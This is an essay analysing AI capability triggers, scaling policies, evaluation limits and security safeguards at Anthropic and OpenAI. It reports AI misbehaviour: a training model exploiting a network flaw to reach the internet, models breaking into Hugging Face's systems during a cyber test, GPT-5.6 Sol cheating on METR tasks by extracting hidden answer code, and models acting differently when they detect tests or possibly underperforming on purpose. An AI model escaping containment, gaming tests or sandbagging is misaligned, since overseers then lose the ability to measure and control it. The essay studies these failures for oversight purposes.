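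Like Anthropic, OpenAI acted before it was certain. In August it tightened controls on its research systems and paused some training. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter limits on network access, permissions and the isolated environments in which models run. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring added about 20 percent to computing costs. OpenAI resumed its largest planned training run on 28 August and began releasing Astra on 3 September, two days after the determination. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities.

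The trigger appears to have held, since the developer imposed safeguards, accepted a delay and restricted access. But it's hard to know how much of this the trigger caused. In July, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a cyber test, and a company might well have paused after that even without a framework. The timing is also a problem for the schedule, because safeguards during development are meant to prevent break-ins like this one, and these came afterwards.

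The next halt had even less to do with capability levels, because it followed an incident that no one had written into the schedule as a trigger. On 20 September a model in training exploited a faulty network setting to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports. OpenAI later shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after safety tests.

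### Why Anthropic dropped its implied pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with a third version. Anthropic (2026) lists three successes of the if-then form: it pushed the company to build better filters, ASL-3 proved feasible at reasonable cost, and other companies and several legislatures adopted similar ideas. Anthropic had also expected that reaching a threshold would produce agreement about the danger, but the test results were too ambiguous. It had expected governments to act as capabilities grew, but they moved slowly.

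The requirements for ASL-4 and above also looked far harder to meet than those for ASL-3. Anthropic had left them largely undefined, but Karnofsky writes that people generally took them to include protecting model weights from state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection that fast without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the company's work so severely that the effect would be similar.

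The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. ASL-3 protections remain in Anthropic's own plans, while protection against state-level theft is now an industry recommendation. Anthropic also removed its description of the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Instead of the pause this implied, it promised a published list of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

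Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic also removed a threshold for AI research. Under the old policy, the next threshold was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and reaching it would have obliged the company to explain how it had brought the risks down to an acceptable level. Anthropic kept a threshold close to the old policy's higher one, at which AI compresses two years of progress into one. The company is no longer obliged to explain how it has reduced the risks, though its recommendations to the industry still include a strong argument for safety. Anthropic therefore raised the trigger level and weakened the response.

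Anthropic's 2023 policy let it loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed this whenever another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund describe the third version as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors did not match them. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

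### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky led the revision and defends it as an improvement. He thinks a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable, as the goal of resisting jailbreaks proved to be. The ASL-4 goals instead left staff to gamble on long shots, or to make small security improvements and hope that the deadline would not come soon. Karnofsky also felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, since finding otherwise could halt the company, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

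Karnofsky also argues that a pause by one company would do little good, because some competitors close behind the leaders would see it as an opportunity. A pause might not alarm the public either. Anthropic might spend a long time unable to show either that its models were safe or that they were dangerous, and if it paused during that time, people might conclude that it was raising a false alarm. Karnofsky doesn't rule out a unilateral pause in some future situation, but he opposes promising one in advance. He doubts that any leading company would keep such a promise, and he would rather a company admit this early than drop the policy once keeping it would hurt the company.

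This defence is stronger if the promise was meant to get safeguards built, because a target that nobody can reach is useless for that and may distort the work. It is weaker if the promise was meant to assure outsiders that Anthropic would stop at a certain point, because the promise was then valuable for applying even when Anthropic had a lot to lose by stopping.

### The objections

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic changed its policy after people had relied on its promise to pause. He accepts that announcing the change was better than quietly breaking the promise, and he doesn't think Anthropic should pause merely because it once said it would. The first policy contained the words "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". When a critic complained that the conditions for a pause were unclear, the Anthropic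 researcher Evan Hubinger replied that they were very clear. Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of the company, says its employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them.

Anthropic's defenders reply that the policy always allowed revisions. One of them, the employee Drake Thomas, concedes that the early text and many employees' statements made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were. He calls this poor judgement that deserves criticism, including of himself. He also says that early discussion of something like the third version was widely accessible to staff by January 2025, four months before ASL-3 took effect and more than a year before the public learned of the change.

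Karnofsky complains that outsiders treated the policy as too hard to change. Mowshowitz answers that the outsiders' anger was the enforcement mechanism. No court enforces a voluntary promise, so the only penalty for breaking it is public anger and a loss of trust in the company. If the company can avoid that penalty by explaining that circumstances have changed, the promise adds little to its good intentions.

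Williams and Freund also initially took a negative view, mainly because they thought dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They think a pause would have been a credible signal that the company took the danger seriously, and they don't expect a report admitting high risk to have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without adopting reports like Anthropic's, and that Anthropic still largely assesses its own work. They suggest it could have made firm commitments that would have placed little burden on it, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability.

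After comparing the alternatives, they came to support dropping the promise, on balance. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and later used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that it was adding little risk. They think it was more honest to drop the promise and explain why. Their argument about Anthropic's options in February 2026 is persuasive, but it doesn't excuse the earlier statements, and it depends partly on their belief that Anthropic was never likely to pause.

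### The revised trigger fires

Anthropic changed the new policy's threshold for AI research again before publishing its *Risk Report* (2026) in August. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that there are now two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at competitive cost. The other is that Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of it.

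On 10 November 2026, days before its shares were due to start trading, Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected of future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The safety report for its newest released model, dated a day earlier, concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold by itself.

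This supports part of Karnofsky's defence. He predicted that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest about risk once an unwelcome finding no longer carried excessive consequences, and nine months later the company declared a major threshold met based on a forecast. One case doesn't prove him right, and Anthropic's reporting has been imperfect. METR, which reviewed the unredacted August report, thought the public version understated how much AI was speeding up research. Outsiders can't check the November forecast because Anthropic hasn't disclosed which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects.

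Meethe threshold, however, has mild consequences. According to Zinner, Anthropic plans to record its critical development work and have AI search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour. It also plans ambitious security research, deeper checks on its models' goals and behaviour, and better testing of its filters. Its recommendations for the industry are more demanding, but it says it can't commit to following them on its own. Under the old policy, as Karnofsky describes it, people expected the highest AI research threshold to require protection that only a pause or something close to it could provide. Less than nine months before it declared the threshold met, Anthropic had thus changed it from a point where development had to wait for safeguards to a point where work on safeguards starts. The old and new thresholds aren't exactly comparable, because the wording changed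 and a forecast alone might not have met the old one.

### OpenAI rewrites its framework

OpenAI has also changed its rules near a threshold. In May 2026, when it published a separate document on legal compliance, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. On 18 August, eleven days after the first warning about Astra, it announced that it was rewriting the framework.

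So far the rewrite seems to add requirements. OpenAI accepted the burden of more monitoring, and in November it described "safety cases", structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for the next stage. IT之家 also reports a new control system that can stop research models' output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. These changes weaken the claim that companies only ever loosen their rules. But practices that a company introduces after an incident are not yet a rule about what it will do at the next threshold. The exception for rivals, for example, matters most when a competitor has already released a comparable model, and OpenAI was not in that position when it restricted Astra.

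### Do triggers give way when they bind?

Critics of these frameworks suspect that companies keep a trigger while it is easy to comply with and revise it once it would force them to stop. The record is partly consistent with this suspicion. Anthropic put the ASL-3 filters in place on time, and OpenAI imposed safeguards and a short delay before releasing Astra. Both companies could meet the requirements within months and without too great a burden. But Anthropic dropped the implied pause for thresholds where it expected compliance to take years. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic had already changed some requirements when they were inconvenient.

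The early thresholds were poorly specified, but that is a reason to write clearer ones and doesn't explain why Anthropic removed the pause. Thomas says the first versions contained huge ambiguities about what counted as a commitment. In 2023 no one could have written precise rules for models several generations away, and OpenAI's framework needed changes too. The ASL-3 threshold was also ambiguous, and Anthropic resolved the doubt by acting. The main difference at the higher levels was how burdensome compliance would be.

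A stronger explanation is the argument that a company achieves little by pausing alone. If it stops for two years and its competitors don't, dangerous models arrive at about the same time, and a careful developer has lost its influence over them. Nobody has tested this with a long pause. OpenAI's halts in 2026 lasted days or weeks and followed incidents that were clearly problems, unlike an ambiguous result on a biology test. They show that a leading company can stop briefly without collapsing, but they provide very little evidence about stopping for years.

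Companies also make sacrifices for safety that no trigger requires. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, published on thezvi, describes an exchange in which the policy advocate Nathan Calvin accused Anthropic of abandoning its commitment to slow down or stop. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, replied with a list of sacrifices that included very strict biology filters and the delayed release of its Mythos model. The list is evidence that Anthropic sometimes puts safety ahead of revenue, but it is weaker evidence about triggers, because a government or a hospital can't plan around restraint that a company decides on case by case.

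Both companies now want rules that would also bind their competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, but proposes laws that would limit how fast AI may improve itself and control the pace of the most advanced development. On 30 November OpenAI proposed that developers should have to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold, under common rules that would not put careful companies at a disadvantage. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that developers would first have to show that people can monitor a system's behaviour well enough. This is close to the original if-then commitment, except that a shared rule would replace a single company's promise.

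Until such rules exist, it would be unwise to assume that a voluntary gate will stay shut. In the earlier example with a doubling time of four months, a margin of 0.75 doublings was enough for a gate that everyone obeys, while a start signal needed three. If a planner relies on the smaller margin and the developer turns the gate into a start signal before it closes, capability reaches the harm threshold just as evaluators confirm that it has passed the trigger level. The public is then unprotected for the nine months it takes to build the safeguard. A planner who chooses three doublings from the start avoids that gap but has to act earlier.

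## What a trigger needs from capability tests

Anthropic and OpenAI both applied safeguards because their tests could not rule out a capability that would trigger the safeguards. Weak tests increase the measurement delay m and the test error e in the timing conditions. Both stay small only if the tests meet four requirements.

A test has *validity* if it measures the dangerous capability itself, such as skill at growing viruses, rather than something that often accompanies it, such as knowledge of virology. Good *elicitation* means that evaluators get the model to perform as well as it would for a determined user with suitable tools. A test has enough *range* if it still separates strong models from stronger ones, and enough *speed* if its results arrive while they still apply to the models people are using.

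Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is, so the trigger fires late. If a test has too little range, nobody can tell how much of the margin is left. Slow tests add to m directly. A test with poor validity can make the trigger fire too late or too early.

### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with the laboratory skills needed to make a virus. The trial recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Researchers randomly gave 77 of them the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology, and gave the other 76 only the internet.

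Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They worked alone on harmless tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave them a protocol or told them which materials to use. The people who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8 percent against 55.3 percent), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from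 0.74 to 2.62.

That interval runs from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling. The trial was too small to narrow it because far fewer people finished than expected. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the rates they saw, they had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but a developer could not use it to show that the models gave no dangerous help.

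The trial is nonetheless a more valid test than a set of questions. The models had outperformed experts on written tests of laboratory troubleshooting, yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest the results differ because experts write the test questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image. A trigger based on a model's ability to diagnose a failed experiment from a photograph could therefore fire for a model that gives many novices no such help, because they never send it a photograph.

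Even this trial differs from the real task. Participants had 156 hours in the laboratory, while Karnofsky's example of a harm threshold allows a novice six months, so the trial was harder in that respect. But they didn't have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials or combine the steps into one project, which made it easier. No one knows whether the trial was harder or easier overall.

### The zone of ambiguity

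Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly. It can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high either, a situation Anthropic calls a "zone of ambiguity".

This happens because easy tests can give good evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability, but not that it has one. A model that can't answer questions about growing viruses almost certainly can't coach somebody through growing them, but one that can answer them has met only one of many preconditions. Karnofsky (2024) had warned of this over a year earlier in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, writing that easy evaluations would eventually provide neither reassurance nor clear signs of danger.

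Harder studies could resolve the ambiguity, but they are slow. The trial by Hong and colleagues ended on 22 August 2025, and their paper is dated 18 February 2026, almost six months later. Most of the models in it were from the first half of 2025, although participants got GPT-5 for the last two weeks. By the time the paper came out, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. On a measure of coding ability, that model could handle tasks of about 12 hours, two doublings from GPT-5's three hours or so (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). AI capabilities in biology may have grown more slowly, but a reader in February 2026 could not have learned from the trial whether the newest model was safe to release without filters.

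Anthropic had the same problem with the laboratory trial it supported, because more powerful models were available by the time such studies were finished. A company can see results some months before publication, but it still has to recruit participants and give them time to fail and try again.

A developer can spend a long time between losing the case for low risk and gaining a compelling case for high risk. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky calls this gap "potentially vast". A trigger that fires only on proof of danger may not fire in that gap.

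### Getting a model to do its best

A model's score depends on how testers use it. Before measuring a model, METR staff try it on a few practice tasks and choose a *scaffold*, the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that they then run each test task six times and check whether the model had enough computing budget to finish. Without these steps, a poor choice of scaffold could be mistaken for a lack of ability.

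Karnofsky thinks an evaluation has to estimate how close a model can come to the dangerous capability when people use it effectively. For persuasion, that would mean hiring professional persuaders and having them make a serious effort to use AI to beat the best existing campaigns.

Effective use is harder to define when the threat is a novice. Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of training in using AI models, and the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day. Those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Perhaps the models could offer little help, or perhaps the participants didn't know how to get it. A test of what novices can do today should include their clumsy prompting. But a safeguard has to work for as long as the model is in use. Over that time, novices will get more practice, and somebody may build a tool that does the prompting for them. A trigger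 level should therefore depend on what a model can do with good prompting.

A model may also distort its own test results. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues warns that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, and that some then behave differently. If a model is more careful whenever it detects a test, evaluators may mistake caution for inability. A model could also, in principle, fail on purpose, although better behaviour during a test doesn't prove that it is hiding skills.

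Evaluators have some ways to check whether test results are misleading. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. METR also had OpenAI complete a checklist, and the answers made METR more confident that the measurements weren't misleading. The AI review works only if the written reasoning reflects how the model reaches its answers, and the checklist works only if the developer answers correctly.

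Obvious misbehaviour is easier to deal with than hidden misbehaviour. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from June 2026, cheating on many tasks, and was reassured that the cheating was so easy to see. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* quotes METR's warning that it might worry more if future models misbehaved far less, because they might have learned to evade detection.

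### METR's measurement ceiling

METR's best-known measure is the *50% time horizon*, the length of task at which METR predicts a model will succeed half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs to do the task. The one-hour and 64-hour tasks in the worked example are on a similar scale, so the measure shows what happens to a trigger when models become too capable for the test to measure.

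To place a model on the scale, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Once a model solves the hardest tasks, the test can't set an upper limit on the estimate. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks in the version of the test that METR used until late 2026 were meant to take people 16 hours or more. METR labelled all measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

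The estimates had become shaky even below that. For Claude Opus 4.6, Lee gives a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, almost four doublings wide. METR's Joel Becker told him that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. Choices in the analysis also mattered more than before. METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake that had little effect on older models but lowered the horizons of recent ones by up to 20 percent.

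The measurement failed completely for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended on how METR treated these attempts. The three values in the table come from *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026). The last column compares them with the harm threshold of 64-hour tasks from the worked example.

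| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | Distance from a 64-hour harm threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard rule | about 11.3 hours | 2.5 doublings below |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (interval: 13 to 11,400) | slightly above |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | more than 2 doublings above |

A planner with a trigger at eight-hour tasks would know from any of these values that the trigger had fired. With a doubling time of four months, the first value would leave ten months before the danger arrived, but with the other two it would already have arrived. METR considers none of the values a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, so evaluators can sometimes reach a conclusion without a usable score.

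In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the critic Gary Marcus disputes the idea that models have outgrown the test. He points out that the ceiling applies at 50 percent success, and that the same tasks leave plenty of room at 80 percent. METR finds very similar trends at the two levels, so a planner could use an 80 percent horizon to track growth for somewhat longer. That horizon is less useful for judging the danger itself, because an attacker who can try ten times doesn't need a tool that works eight times out of ten.

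METR has since added harder tasks, some far longer than the old ones and others more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*; their full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgement. When METR had models design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

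Longer tasks are expensive to add because METR first pays people to do them, to find out how long they take. Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many experienced programmers would have to take weeks off work to do it. Each further doubling of task length doubles the cost per task.

The open-ended tasks address a separate problem of validity. METR's older tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, unlike much real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that by October 2026 the company's agents could complete, without help, 46 percent of its own research tasks that take two to four hours and 35 percent of those that take four to eight. On METR's tasks, an Anthropic model had reached a 50 percent horizon of at least 16 hours that spring. The two figures come from different models and ways of estimating human time, but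 the gap is large. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes that benchmark trends greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. If he is right, a trigger based on such a benchmark fires too early, and a planner who raises the threshold to compensate has to guess by how much.

### Repeated tests and shared blind spots

Developers can respond to unreliable tests by repeating them. Suppose a developer tests its best model every three months, and each round has a 70 percent chance of detecting that the model has passed the trigger level. If the rounds are independent, the chance of missing a crossing is 30 percent after one round, 9 percent after two, and 2.7 percent (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) after three.

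If a model crosses the trigger level the day after a round of tests, the third round that could detect it comes nine months later. So a planner who wants to catch about 97 percent of crossings has to set m to nine months instead of three. With a doubling time of four months and a lead time of nine months, this increases the margin from 3 doublings to 4.5.

The rounds may also share a blind spot. For example, they may all use the same written questions and never test practical coaching, or the same staff may use the same weak prompts. If a blind spot explains all of the misses, the second and third rounds miss every crossing that the first one misses. The table includes an intermediate case in which every round misses the same 20 percent of crossings and detects 87.5 percent of the others, so a single round still detects 70 percent overall.

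| Share of crossings missed after | Independent rounds | Partly shared blind spot | Fully shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 rounds | 9% | 21.3% | 30% |
| 3 rounds | 2.7% | 20.2% | 30% |

A developer who looked only at the first round could not tell these cases apart. In the middle case, the second round helps a little and the third barely helps, so the money would be better spent on a different kind of test. Written questions, a laboratory study and an attempt by outside experts are less likely to fail for the same reason, though they still could if the model recognises all of them as tests.

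The example treats the model's ability as fixed after the crossing. In practice, models keep improving, which usually makes a capability easier to detect in later rounds of testing. This helps only if the tests detect the capability before the model reaches the harm threshold.

### Acting when nobody can rule the capability out

Another remedy is for the developer to act once tests can no longer rule out a capability, rather than waiting until they demonstrate it. Anthropic did this with its ASL-3 protections and OpenAI with its High and Critical levels. This shortens the measurement delay considerably, because the developer doesn't have to wait for a laboratory trial before switching on the filters.

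Requiring proof that a model is safe, rather than proof that it is dangerous, causes more false alarms. Suppose a company tests ten models, nine below the trigger level and one above it. If it restricts only models proven dangerous, a test with a detection rate of 0.7 misses the dangerous model three times in ten and seldom flags a harmless one. If it restricts every model the tests don't clear, and they can clear only a third of the harmless ones, it catches the dangerous model almost every time but also restricts six harmless ones.

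As models improve, the tests can rule out dangerous capabilities in fewer of them. Once every new model passes the quick biology tests, every new model sets off the trigger, and when this starts depends on how difficult the tests are. A company with easy questions would introduce its filters a year or more before one with hard questions, even if their models were equally capable. The rule then gives protection but little information about when the danger arrives.

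This also weakens the public case for action, as Anthropic found when its ambiguous results didn't lead people to agree about the danger. Being unable to rule out a danger may be a good reason for a company to run a filter, but it is harder to persuade a legislature to impose a costly requirement on a whole industry for that reason. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky says it was a mistake to imagine a single line that companies would cross early enough to prevent serious risk, but late enough for calls for global action to have a realistic chance of success.

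The rule therefore works best when the safeguard isn't too burdensome for a company to tolerate several false alarms. Filters against weapons advice come close to meeting this condition. The rule is less suited to a pause of several years, because a company that promised one whenever it couldn't exclude a capability might have to stop just because its tests were poor.

### Limit evals

Karnofsky proposes reducing the uncertainty by planning the hardest tests in advance. These *limit evals* are the hardest evaluations of a dangerous capability that people could in principle run, and use for important decisions, within a year or so. For biological weapons, a limit eval might test whether a model can guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon.

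In a cybersecurity test, specialists typical of a moderately resourced state programme would use the model to attempt attacks as difficult as those of the best intelligence services. They would target only organisations that had agreed to take part, leave sensitive data alone, and report how they got in. To test a narrower skill, finding unknown software flaws, experienced researchers would get early access to a model, and evaluators would measure whether it helped them find flaws much faster. An old precedent is the Nth Country Experiment, in which a US weapons laboratory challenged new physics PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without classified information.

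Limit evals are a last resort for when a model has passed every easier test. If it passes the limit eval too, there is no practical way left to show that it lacks the capability, so Karnofsky argues that the developer should assume a strong possibility of danger and act. Limit evals also help evaluators design faster tests. Once evaluators have described the limit eval, they can look for a skill required to pass it. A model that lacks this skill would also fail the limit eval, and testing for the skill takes days instead of months.

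The second use seems more practical because running a limit eval is slow and expensive. The trial by Hong and colleagues is fairly close to a limit eval for biology, although it left out obtaining materials and combining the steps. It took 153 people and eight weeks and still couldn't reliably detect a doubling of the odds. By a standard approximation, a trial with the same low completion rate would need roughly 650 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. A longer trial in which more people finished could use fewer participants, but its results would come later.

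Karnofsky accepts that a model could pass a limit eval and still lack the capability in the outside world, where conditions are less controlled. A model could also fail despite having the capability if the participants use it badly. A developer can shorten the measurement delay by recruiting participants and booking a laboratory before any model needs the test.

### Pressure on the people who decide

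Ambiguous tests leave room for judgement, and the people judging often work for the company that would have to bear the consequences. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that he felt pressure at Anthropic to find that its models lacked dangerous capabilities and that its safeguards were on track to be strong enough.

Such pressure can have an effect even if nobody falsifies anything. Suppose a company had promised to stop at 24-hour tasks and its new model produced the three values in METR's table. The company could cite METR's standard rule, report 11.3 hours and carry on. Staff could also put less effort into elicitation, or treat a small trial with no significant result as proof of safety. Each choice might look reasonable on its own. Vague thresholds make this easier, and Karnofsky noted in 2024 that phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance" leave a lot open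 to interpretation.

Karnofsky's answer was to make an unwelcome finding less damaging to the company. That may well improve the reports, but it weakens the consequences of a finding. With outside evaluators, the consequences could stay demanding, because the evaluators don't lose revenue when a threshold is crossed. They are also likely to choose different tasks and prompts from the developer's own staff, so the two groups are less likely to miss the same things.

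Developers have so far kept considerable control over outside testers. METR (2026) had ten business days of access for its test of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and used five tasks. It did not try to verify whether the model had passed any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published about GPT-5.6 Sol.

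METR had much deeper access in a later study. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that METR spent 11 weeks investigating how far AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, and found that benchmark scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, by her reading of the findings and of Anthropic's policy, the company had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

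Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information from the study. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It adds that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on a question where, METR says, much of the evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

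Outside evaluators also need time to test a model. A standard time-horizon measurement takes METR at least one to two weeks, and its results page, as updated in May 2026, still lacked three recent models. During the 11-week study, Anthropic finished training at least one more unreleased model. An outside determination is therefore most useful if evaluators have continuous access to a developer's models, including unreleased ones, so that they don't have to negotiate access and set up their tests after a new model is finished.

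## How a trigger can fire too late

Even if a test is accurate and the developer follows its rule, a safeguard can come too late. It may take longer to build than the danger takes to arrive. A new model may be so much better than the last that it passes the whole margin between two tests. Or the harm may come from a model that the trigger doesn't cover, such as one still in internal use or one from another developer. A gate handles jumps in capability well, but it handles slow safeguards only through a pause that could last years, and it does little about other developers' models.

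### When the safeguard takes years to build

Protecting model weights from foreign governments is one safeguard that is very slow to put in place. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Security Level 3 (SL3) should stop cybercrime groups and disloyal employees, and SL5 should stop the few top-priority operations of the most capable states. At SL5, a company keeps its weights on a completely isolated network except when it needs them to serve customers. It also has eight independent layers of security, compared with two at SL3. RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that parts of the work might take years.

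Companies started well below that level. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, the head of the industry-wide SL5 Task Force estimated that most leading developers had roughly finished SL2 and were moving towards SL3.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the task force's first draft standard, concentrates on work that can't be done quickly. Companies need new buildings, shielded against eavesdropping on the signals that computers give off. They need chips that protect the model weights even when an attacker controls the rest of the computer. These chip features take years to develop, and companies have to request them while the chipmaker is still designing the chip. Companies also need to vet staff so thoroughly that they may need government help. The task force wants all this to be possible by 2028 or 2029.

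If this work takes three years and capability doubles every four months, capability will double nine times before the work is done. In the worked example, where the harm threshold is 64-hour tasks, the trigger would therefore have to be set at tasks of seven and a half minutes, even with no measurement delay. The best models in that example can already do one-hour tasks, so the trigger should have fired a year ago, and better testing cannot recover the lost time.

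Anthropic faced this problem in early 2026, when Karnofsky saw no plausible way to get protection against state attackers within about two years without a pause or its equivalent. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he calls the necessary measures extreme and says they are incompatible in the near term with developing AI at high speed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that, by default, SL5 will probably arrive after AI has reached the thresholds for automating AI research. Yet Thiergart and colleagues say a main reason for having SL5 is that a company is approaching full automation of that research.

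In principle, a gate solves this problem by stopping development until the security is ready. But the pause could last for years, and Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause when it faced that possibility. A gate is also less useful for weight security than for filters. A developer can withhold a model from customers until its filters are ready, but evaluators can only test a model that exists, so its weights are already on the company's servers when the trigger fires. Stopping the next training run doesn't make those servers more secure.

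The developer could delete the weights or move them somewhere safer. An essay for IFP, a US think tank, by the lead author of RAND's report, proposes that the government build small, highly secure data centres for models that turn out, after training, to need such protection. These centres could run a model but not train one from scratch. Full-scale versions would cost tens of billions of dollars, and the essay warns that if the United States needed this level of security tomorrow, it would still be years away from having it.

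The task force proposes splitting the lead time. Companies would do the slow work in advance, which in practice means by a set date, and could then activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. If they manage this, only the last six months of the lead time have to fit between the trigger and the danger. With a three-month measurement delay and a four-month doubling time, the necessary margin falls from almost ten doublings to 2.25, and the trigger could be set at 13-hour tasks.

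Nobody has yet tested the six-month goal. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether companies could still train a model across several sites under their rules, which limit how much data can leave the most protected areas. They also leave open whether anyone can reliably detect data that an attacker has tampered with to corrupt a model. If these problems remain unsolved, a company might hesitate to use the buildings even when they are ready.

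### When a model jumps past the margin

In the worked example, the second planner chose a margin of 1.5 doublings between the trigger, at 23-hour tasks, and the harm threshold, at 64-hour tasks. Suppose a developer tests a model that falls just short of 23 hours, so the trigger does not fire. The next model is 1.5 doublings better and can do 64-hour tasks. The trigger works as designed both times, but it first fires on a model that has already reached the harm threshold.

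The jump has used up the entire margin. If the trigger is a start signal and the developer releases the model at once, the public has no protection for the twelve months that the response takes. To absorb the jump, the planner would have needed a margin of three doublings, with 1.5 for the growth expected during the response and 1.5 for the jump.

Real models have made large jumps. AISI uses a simulated attack on a company network, called "The Last Ones", which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that no AI system had completed it until Anthropic's Mythos Preview did in April 2026. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model. It completed the attack in six of ten attempts, and a second simulation, which no model had solved before,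 in three of ten. A developer that tests only when it launches a new product could therefore miss a jump between two versions of the same product.

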